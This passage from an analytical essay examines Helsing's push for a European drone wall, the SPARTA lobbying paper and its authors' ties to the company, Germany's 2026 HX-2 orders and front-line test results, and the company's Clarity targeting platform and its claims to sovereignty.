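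But Europe cannot replace American targeting data as fast as Scherf hoped to build the wall. Helsing and the Norwegian manufacturer Kongsberg plan a European satellite network for surveillance and targeting, which the Kongsberg executive Eirik Lie dates to 2029 in *Norway's Kongsberg and Germany's Helsing team up*. A wall ready in 2026 would have to rely on American data or existing European satellites for about three years. CSIS's *Strategic Ambition vs Structural Dependency* notes that Europe also relies heavily on foreign launch companies, above all SpaceX, to put satellites into orbit. The German institute SWP is a little more hopeful in *European Autonomy in Space*, pointing out that Europe has shown it can build and launch its own rockets and must now make them affordable.

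Few people in this debate want Europe to make everything itself. ECFR's *Code, clouds, satellite* recommends control over whatever could halt or blind an operation, such as mission software, data links, satellite services and updates, but not over every supply chain. Jeannette zu Fürstenberg of General Catalyst, an American venture capital firm that has invested in Helsing, accepted in October 2025 that Europe should work with the United States on the Patriot air defence system and the F-35 jet. She wanted sovereignty where there were "credible players like Helsing". Reil also argued on ethical grounds that Europeans should decide for themselves how much autonomy a weapon may have. But buying from Helsing does not achieve this unless governments also set the rules.

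Ned Baker, who runs Helsing's British business, combined these themes in *Defence Tech for a Strong Europe*, an opinion article that Helsing sponsored for the London arms fair DSEI in September 2025. He calls for European technological autonomy, the use of data and autonomous systems on a large scale, and an "industrial renaissance". His best point is that armies admire new weapons at exhibitions but neglect the factories that would have to replace them in a war. He also writes that "capital will follow contracts" and asks governments to make strategic investments in the companies that supply these weapons, which include Helsing.

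Helsing develops products before it has a contract. Its leaders say that companies like theirs spend 30 to 40% on research, compared with about 3% at traditional contractors, and that this moves the risk from governments to investors. Taxpayers benefit from this if the product fails. If it works, the investors expect large orders, and the company has a strong reason to persuade governments that they need it.

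Köhler went further and argued that Europe should concentrate its money. He said the EU divides its funds among many countries and companies instead of picking champions. A small firm that works only on drone autonomy may look competitive for a few years, until an American company with 10, 100 or 1,000 times the resources overtakes it. His argument has merit for training large AI models, which requires expensive computers and scarce staff. Reil put the cost of a competitive European company at a couple of billion euros and warned that latecomers could not catch up after five to seven years.

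The case for several suppliers is strongest for the drones themselves. A ministry with a choice can compare prices and test results, and it can switch suppliers if one company falls behind or changes hands. Using different designs also makes the drones harder to jam, because a method that stops one may not stop another. Ukraine expanded its output with many manufacturers. Germany had alternatives by mid-2025, when Table.Media reported that the drone maker Quantum Systems was planning to cooperate with Airbus, and Rheinmetall with the American company Anduril. Governments could fund shared AI research and still buy from competing manufacturers if the software worked on all of their drones. Helsing's own proposal for open interfaces would make this easier. Germany had to decide how far to divide the work among suppliers when it placed its order in 2026.

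### The SPARTA paper

On 5 March 2025, over two weeks before dpa published Scherf's proposal, committees of the Bundestag received a nine-page paper with the same idea. *Abhängigkeit oder Selbstbehauptung* (2025), "dependence or self-assertion", asked Germany to start a European programme called SPARTA, the Strategic Protection and Advanced Resilience Technology Alliance. Its named authors were zu Fürstenberg; Tom Enders, a former chief executive of Airbus; René Obermann, the chairman of Airbus; and Moritz Schularick, president of the Kiel Institute for the World Economy. They wanted at least €400 billion for defence over a decade, and argued that Germany had so far spent 99 times as much on large, complex weapons as on newer technology.

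The paper lists eleven programmes, and Helsing had a product, a project or a partnership for seven of them in 2025:

| SPARTA programme | Helsing's closest offer in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Drone wall with several tens of thousands of strike drones | HX-2 |
| Refitting existing weapons to work with and against drones | Altra software |
| Satellites to watch the eastern flank, with real-time analysis | Partnership with the space company Loft Orbital |
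| Underwater surveillance of the Baltic | SG-1 glider and Lura software |
| Protection against cyberattacks and sabotage | None |
| European "combat cloud" for battlefield data | Altra, in part |
| Electronic warfare | Eurofighter upgrade |
| Uncrewed combat aircraft | AI pilot and the planned Europa jet |
| Missile and drone defence | None |
| Hypersonic missiles | None |
| Nuclear cooperation with France and Britain | None |

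The striking overlap does not prove that the authors wrote the list for Helsing. The company was trying to work on land, at sea and in the air, so almost any list of new military technology would have included some of its plans. Helsing presented its underwater system and its jet only after the paper appeared. The authors also recommended the A400M and C-295 transport aircraft and the MRTT tanker, all of which Airbus makes.

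Unlike Scherf's dpa interview, SPARTA gives nuclear weapons a large role. It describes nuclear deterrence as a central pillar of strategic stability and calls for Germany to help France and Britain extend theirs, while staying in NATO's nuclear arrangements. A drone wall might stop Russian tanks (deterrence by denial), but Europe would still need the threat of retaliation (deterrence by punishment) if Russia then threatened to use the nuclear weapons that, according to SPARTA, Moscow has stationed in Kaliningrad.

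SPARTA is not a Helsing document, but two of its authors had ties to the company. Helsing announced in March 2022 that Enders was joining its board of directors (Helsing, 2022), but this does not establish whether he was still on the board in 2025. Zu Fürstenberg's firm, General Catalyst, invested in Helsing's €600 million round in June 2025, according to YPOG (2025), which does not give the size of the firm's stake. General Catalyst had also invested in earlier rounds.

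The paper did not mention the board seat or the investment. Enders, zu Fürstenberg and colleagues (2025) republished it in the April issue of *Wirtschaftsdienst*, an economics journal, with a note that they had written it as private persons. Their biographies in the journal mention General Catalyst and Obermann's post at Airbus, but not Helsing. Disclosing both ties would have helped readers judge the proposal, even though authors can sincerely hold views that benefit them and Enders had publicly supported Helsing's cause for years.

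A later lobbying disclosure also casts some doubt on the claim to have written privately. In November 2025 La Famiglia GmbH, a Berlin company that zu Fürstenberg heads and that advises General Catalyst, entered the paper as its own lobbying in the Lobbyregister, Germany's public register of lobbyists. Lobbyregister's *Forderung die Initiierung eines europäischen SPARTA-Programms* (2026) links the paper to a bill to speed up military procurement. In Lobbyregister's *La Famiglia GmbH* (2026), the company states that it draws on topics relevant to General Catalyst's investments but does not lobby for any individual investment.

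IMI's writers see SPARTA as part of a campaign. Marischka calls the drone wall "a proposal from industry". Franz Enders (not Tom Enders) places the paper in the "start-up lobby" and describes a parallel media campaign centred on Scherf. The dates and shared interests fit this account but do not show that Scherf and the authors coordinated. "Start-up lobby" is also an odd description of the chairman of Airbus and the head of an economic institute.

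### Helsing's own lobbying

Helsing first registered as a lobbyist on 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. A legal deadline is a more likely reason for the timing than the invasion. The law on the register had come into force only on 1 January, as Allianz Rechtssicherheit's *Handreichung Lobbyregister 2024* (2024) explains, and the consultancies Brunswick Group and EUTOP registered on the same day as Helsing.

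| Year | Company | Spending | Lobbying staff | Mandates from others | Declared legislative aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Helsing GmbH | €150,001–160,000 | 1–10 people | None | No such field in the entry |
| 2023 | Helsing GmbH | €360,001–370,000 | 2.25 full-time posts | None | None |
| 2024 | Helsing Germany GmbH | €520,001–530,000 | 2.30 full-time posts | None | None |
| 2025 | Helsing Germany GmbH | €520,001–530,000 | 2.30 full-time posts | One, unpaid, from its parent | None |
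| 2025 | Helsing SE, the parent | €1–10,000 | 0.01 full-time posts | None | None |

Helsing's lobbying spending more than tripled between 2022 and 2024, according to Lobbyregister's *Helsing Germany GmbH* (2025). The 2026 entry shows that it stayed the same in 2025, the year of the drone wall campaign, at half a million euros, which is not much for a company that raised €600 million that year. The register had no spending figures for 2026 by June, but Helsing disclosed for the first time in its entry of 1 June 2026 that it also paid others to lobby for it. By September 2025, Helsing had also joined the German Council on Foreign Relations, whose president is Tom Enders. Many companies belong to such bodies, and membership alone is no evidence of influence.

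Helsing declared no legislative aims in any of these years, even while its founders were calling for tens of thousands of drones. In the register, such aims are changes to laws and regulations, whereas a government can buy drones with a budget and a contract. The drone wall does appear in the register through one of Helsing's investors, La Famiglia, whose entry for the SPARTA paper names a bill.

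## The argument tested by contracts, combat and ownership, 2026

By 11 February 2026, two weeks before German politicians voted on their army's first strike drones, Scherf had told *Der Spiegel* that Europeans should be able to act militarily on NATO's eastern flank "as much as possible – purely European". According to osna.fm's *Kamikaze Drone Maker Helsing Calls for Europe to Arm NATO's Eastern Flank*, he wanted governments to order more weapons from European factories and quickly change the EU's strict procurement rules. Recalling his years as a defence ministry adviser, he complained that "it's often easier to buy a U.S. product than a European one".

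The qualification "as much as possible" is sensible because Europe has no substitute for some American weapons. The demand also suits Helsing, which would face fewer competitors if governments bought only European drones.

### The first German order

On 25 February the Bundestag's budget committee approved about €270 million for 4,300 HX-2s and a similar sum for 2,200 Virtus drones from Stark, a German rival. Großwald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement* describes this as the first part of a framework worth up to €4.4 billion through 2029. But the committee capped purchases at €1 billion per manufacturer and required another vote before the ministry could spend more. The Greens raised concerns about the American investor Peter Thiel's stake in Stark.

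The order averages about €63,000 for each HX-2, more than twice the $30,000 expected in early 2025, but the two figures are not directly comparable. A Bundeswehr press text in CPM Defence Network's *VIRTUS und HX-2 schließen Hot-Strike-Kampagne erfolgreich ab* (2026) explains that the contracts let development, testing, qualification and preparation for use run partly in parallel. Some of the €270 million therefore probably pays for this work, and perhaps for launchers and ground stations, so the drone itself may cost much less than €63,000. Later batches should show how much less. If the average stayed at €63,000, the stockpile of 200,000 that Helsing's team described in 2025 would cost about €12.6 billion.

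The order is also small by Helsing's own standards. An army that used 2,000 systems a day would use up 4,300 in just over two days, or both companies' drones in just over three. The estimate of 2,000 a day was for the whole German army in a full-scale war, while these drones are meant first for one brigade, the German armoured brigade in Lithuania. But even the full €1 billion would buy only about 16,000 HX-2s at the same average price, enough for eight days at that rate. Germany has accepted that its army needs strike drones but has not agreed to build a drone wall.

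The German defence ministry has not firmly ordered all 4,300 HX-2 drones. Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026), citing the German defence site hartpunkt, reports that by November the firm orders covered only the drones needed for testing. The Bundestag allows the ministry to buy the rest only after the drone passes qualification.

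The Bundeswehr's approach partly matched how Helsing wanted governments to buy. It involved future users in the tests early, so that engineers could act on their comments, and wrote innovation clauses into the contracts because the technology changes quickly. But it also defined conditions for ending a contract and still required formal qualification before mass production. This is more cautious than the rolling approval Helsing proposed in 2024, which is reasonable for a new weapon with a disputed record.

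Germany also declined to pick a single champion, as Köhler had recommended. It is buying a third strike drone, Rheinmetall's FV-014, which will be qualified later than the other two because the ministry bought it later. Each of the three suppliers can therefore expect smaller orders, which makes a large factory harder to justify.

In October Großwald reported that the Bundeswehr would form its first drone regiment in 2027, with 600 soldiers. The defence minister, Boris Pistorius, wants it to support the brigade in Lithuania. The regiment's size fits Gady's earlier point that drones still need many soldiers around them, but it does not show whether drones need fewer soldiers than artillery would for the same effect.

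### What happened at the front

The committee voted after a month of bad press about the HX-2. On 19 January Bloomberg reported that the drone had problems taking off in Ukrainian trials and lacked some of the AI components meant to let it operate autonomously. Three people also said that jamming near the front cut the link between Helsing's drones and their operators. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (2026), Bloomberg had seen a presentation dated 20 November 2025 from a unit in the German defence ministry. Kyiv Post adds that Bloomberg had also spoken to five people in Germany and Ukraine who knew how the drones performed.

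The tests took place with Ukraine's 14th Regiment, a drone unit, according to Espreso's *Ukraine suspends orders for Helsing's AI drones following battlefield test setbacks* (2026). Only a quarter of the drones launched, and three of Bloomberg's sources blamed mechanical problems with the catapult. Separately, the German newspaper *Die Welt* cited a Ukrainian document sent to the German ministry, which said the HX-2 hit its target in five of 14 cases. The newspaper attributed most of the failures to the system itself, not to Russian air defences, according to Militarnyi's *WELT*. The video link was unstable, the drone had trouble acquiring targets, and its rigid touch controls forced operators into risky manoeuvres.

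Helsing (2026) rejected this account in a statement on the day of the Bloomberg report. It said that the HX-2 had passed its front-line tests, that Ukraine had approved it for use, and that more than six army units wanted to order it. The unit that tested the drone had asked for over 1,000 more. Helsing said it was delivering several hundred a month, and that the HX-2 had hit its target in nearly every military test in Germany, Britain and Kenya. It did not say how many flights were made in any of the three countries.

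Five hits in 14 is a poor result, but the sample is very small. It is consistent with a true hit rate anywhere from about 16% to 61%, so the drone could be mediocre or fairly good, but not one that hits nearly every time under the same conditions. The most likely explanation is that the conditions differed. On a test range, a crew can wait for good weather and repair the catapult, and no enemy is trying to jam the signal. The hit rate at the front matters more for deterrence.

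Five hits in 14 would also raise the cost per hit, to $84,000 at $30,000 a drone, or about €176,000 at the German contract's average price. This is still less than the value of most tanks, but far more than Scherf's "less than 1% of the cost". The HX-2's actual cost per hit may be even higher, because the published accounts do not make clear whether the 14 cases include failed launches. However, a drone that fails to leave the catapult can often be used again.

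The accounts of demand conflict less than they seem to. Bloomberg's sources said that Germany would not order more of the drones until Ukraine showed interest. Individual units may well want more HX-2s while the government in Kyiv prioritizes something else. The units' requests are some evidence that the drone is useful, but weaker evidence than a purchase, because Germany pays for the drones.

Two days after Bloomberg's report, Table.Media's *Helsing drones* (2026) reported that the Bundestag members responsible for defence procurement saw no risk to the German purchase. The later condition that the HX-2 must first qualify is easier to defend than this early confidence.

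The best independent account of the drone in use is *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026), by the German public broadcaster DW. A DW reporter joined a Ukrainian crew near the eastern city of Pokrovsk on a day the crew had chosen for its good weather. At first the motor would not start because the drone had trouble connecting to its ground station. The drone took off on a second attempt, but clouds had moved in, the pilot struggled to navigate, and the crew abandoned the mission. On the next deployment, without the reporter, the crew hit a truck and recorded the strike on video.

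Cloud is a bigger problem for Helsing's argument than the motor fault. Engineers can fix a faulty connection, but the HX-2's camera navigation works only if its camera can see the ground. The Baltic states are often cloudy, so unless better software or another sensor solves this, an invading army can choose a day when a defence that relies on such drones is weakest.

The crew's commander, who uses the call sign Black, liked the HX-2's speed and agility and found it harder to shoot down than other drones. He said it could identify targets on its own but could not tell whether a target had already been destroyed. In a mass attack, several drones might therefore strike the same burnt-out vehicle unless an operator stopped them. He also said the HX-2, like most drones, was vulnerable to electronic warfare. That contradicts the immunity Helsing had advertised, although a drone that loses its link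 can still finish an attack that a person has approved.

The record of Helsing's older drone, the HF-1, is more encouraging. Oleksandr Karpyuk, the unit's senior sergeant, said that it had also done badly at first, but that it went on to hit more than half of its targets in the Pokrovsk area after Helsing acted on soldiers' feedback. This is one soldier's estimate, without a published count, but Karpyuk had no obvious reason to flatter the company and spoke openly about its failures. His account supports one of Helsing's central claims, that its engineers can improve a weapon while soldiers are using it. Karpyuk also wanted to keep working with the HX-2 and said Russia had nothing comparable.

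By then Helsing's own account was more modest. In January it had called the HX-2's front-line performance "documented", but it now told DW that too few of the drones had flown at the front for a "fundamental assessment of performance under wartime conditions", and that engineers were still adapting them to Russian jamming. It did not answer DW's question about the current hit rate. Less than two weeks after DW's article, Helsing (2026) referred to "thousands of units of HX-2" when announcing a new managing director for Ukraine. That many drones should produce enough flights for a meaningful hit rate, if they reach the front and the army records the results.

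The US Army evaluated the HX-2 in Lithuania in June, and in mid-November the drone completed live-warhead tests against hard targets at the Bundeswehr's range in Meppen. Stark's Virtus had passed the same stage in August. The companies had to show that their drones hit the specified targets reliably and that the warheads worked. The Bundeswehr declared both drones' tests successful but did not publish the number of shots or hits, and the overall qualification was not yet complete. *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* (Höller, 2026) reports that the procurement office planned the first deliveries and training before the end of 2026. The brigade in Lithuania is to receive its drones from 2027. Scherf had said in March 2025 that a drone wall could be in place within a year, but by late 2026 Germany was still preparing to train its first crews.

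### Back to software

During the drone tests, Helsing returned to the problem it had started with in 2021, that armies collect more data than they can use. Two projects could make software a larger business for Helsing in Germany than the HX-2.

The first came out of the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a plan for a joint European fighter jet that collapsed in June 2026 after a long dispute between Airbus and the French manufacturer Dassault over who would lead the work. Germany decided to continue alone with one part, the "combat cloud" that lets aircraft, drones, satellites and sensors share information. The government planned to give Helsing a €580 million contract for it, more than twice the value of the first HX-2 order, according to documents seen by Politico and summarised in *Helsing lands Germany's €580M combat-cloud contract* (Stan, 2026).

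On 4 November Helsing gave the German procurement office the first version of MissionOSBw, the mission software at the core of this project. Großwald's *Helsing Hands BAAINBw the MissionOSBw Source Code* (2026) reports that the German state owns the software and received it as source code, the form programmers write and change. The office can therefore inspect the program and, in principle, ask another company to develop it.

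A week later Helsing launched Clarity, a platform that finds military targets in large amounts of data. It competes with Maven, which the American company Palantir makes and the Pentagon and NATO already use. Clarity draws on satellites, drones and other sensors, public sources, written reports and a unit's existing systems. Hundreds of AI agents, each handling a specialised task, search this data for enemy forces and positions. Clarity then shows the results to an operator and prepares the information that a suitable weapon would need.

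*Helsing Clarity aims to 'connect what is seen to what is struck'* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the safeguards that Helsing promises. Clarity proposes a target only if independent sources agree and its confidence is high. An operator reviews the evidence, selects each target and authorises each transfer to a weapon, and the system records the operator's name with each decision. Helsing did not disclose whether any armed force was using Clarity or when it would enter service.

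In *Helsing utmanar Palantir med nytt militärsystem*, an account of Financial Times reporting, Stenlund (2026) writes that Helsing had tested Clarity's technology in Ukraine. Scherf said the company had worked on it since 2021 and spent hundreds of millions of euros. This makes Clarity more than a prototype built to exploit a political moment, but the test in Ukraine could have been anything from a few days' trial to regular use.

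Maven shows why armies want such a system and why its safeguards matter. It reportedly helped American forces carry out more than 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war against Iran. Press reports have also linked it to the targeting behind an American strike in February that killed many people at an Iranian school. Palantir said human error, not AI, was responsible.

Palantir's answer points to a weakness in Clarity's record of names. Linnemann (2026), in *Clarity*, notes that the record would show who made a mistaken decision, but leaves open how much of the responsibility then falls on the operator. A name in a log does not show whether that person had two minutes or two seconds to review the target, or whether a commander had demanded a certain number of targets. A government could reduce the problem by recording the time spent on each review and employing enough reviewers. At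 ten minutes per target, reviewing 1,000 targets a day would require about seven people on duty around the clock. Seven extra people per shift is a small number for a modern army, so speed is a poor excuse for careless approval at this stage of the kill chain.

Helsing also says that Clarity can detect whether people are present at a site but is not intended to track individuals to kill them. This describes the intended use and may not be a technical limit. It could be difficult to stop a customer that runs the system on its own servers from using it differently.

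### How sovereign is the result?

Clarity is Helsing's most explicit attempt to sell sovereignty. "Such a critical capability must be sovereign," Scherf said at the launch (translated). Whether Clarity is sovereign depends on which of the four meanings is used: who owns the company, where Clarity is made, who controls its data and updates, or who decides on its use.

Helsing does best on data and updates. Clarity runs on computers that the customer owns and can connect to weapons from any manufacturer, and EconoTimes' *Helsing Launches Battlefield AI Platform With Human Review of Targets* (2026) reports that customers control its data. Germany went further with MissionOSBw and obtained the source code. These are advantages over a system that a supplier could switch off from abroad. But running software is easier than improving it. The Ukrainian crew near Pokrovsk had a support chat with Helsing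 and was waiting for its staff to come and look at the HX-2's faults. If the supplier withdrew during a war, the army would have to replace that expertise, which could take months even with the source code.

The Bundeswehr ruled out Palantir for its military cloud and AI project in April 2026, and Helsing was one of four or five European companies expected to receive initial contracts to test their systems. Keeping several of them in business would give the ministry more control than replacing an American monopoly with a German one.

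Helsing builds the HX-2 in series at a secret plant in southern Germany, according to a New York Times report relayed by 24 Канал's *Секретний завод у Німеччині випускає ударні дрони зі штучним інтелектом для України*. German Foreign Policy's *‘Resilience factories’* describes the company's plan for plants that would let individual countries produce weapons locally, with as few non-European parts as possible. In June 2026 Helsing also agreed with the explosives manufacturer Eurenco to develop a European warhead for the HX-2. The agreement suggests that Helsing's supply chain was not yet as European as it wanted, even after years of promoting European weapons. The chips may be harder to replace than the warhead, because Europe makes few of the advanced processors on which AI runs, and a local plant offers little security if it runs out of them.

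Ownership has become the most disputed point. On 13 July 2026 Helsing raised $1.8 billion at a valuation of $18 billion from investors including JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs, the Canada Pension Plan's investment board and several American venture capital firms. One of these firms, Lightspeed, co-led the round, according to its lawyers, White & Case. Dina (2026), in *Helsing raises $1.8bn at an $18bn valuation*, pointed out that a company selling sovereignty to European governments had taken much of this money from America. IMI, writing from an antimilitarist position, had already criticised Helsing and comparable firms for depending heavily on private American investment while insisting on European production.

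In its announcement, Helsing (2026) called itself "predominantly European-owned". That is plausible, since $1.8 billion buys only about a tenth of a company worth $18 billion. But Helsing gave no percentage and did not explain how the voting rights were divided. Control can differ from ownership, since a small shareholder can have a veto over a sale and a large one may have little say. The board did not change. Ek and Tom Enders are its co-chairmen, and the other members are zu Fürstenberg, Denis Mercier and the three founders. The SPARTA paper had four authors, two of whom sat on Helsing's board by the summer of 2026.

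American shareholders are probably a smaller risk than American components would be. A pension fund or bank mainly wants a return on its money and cannot stop a German soldier from launching a drone, whereas the US government can restrict exports of important parts. The investors' influence would matter more if Helsing had to choose between European governments and a much larger American market, or if they pressed for a sale to an American company. A European government worried about this should ask for the voting agreements before signing a long contract, rather than rely on the word "predominantly".

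The decision to use the weapons depends least on Helsing. Germany can fire a German drone without asking Washington, which is a clear gain over some American weapons. For Lithuania or Estonia, a German drone is still foreign and would be subject to Berlin's export rules. Targeting remains a weak point because Clarity can analyse satellite images on European servers but cannot supply the images, and Helsing's planned satellites are still years away. NATO's forces in the east would also have to exchange target data with allies who use Maven. Scherf's "purely European" defence may be possible for a strike by a German brigade with German drones, but it is much less feasible for the larger operation around that strike.
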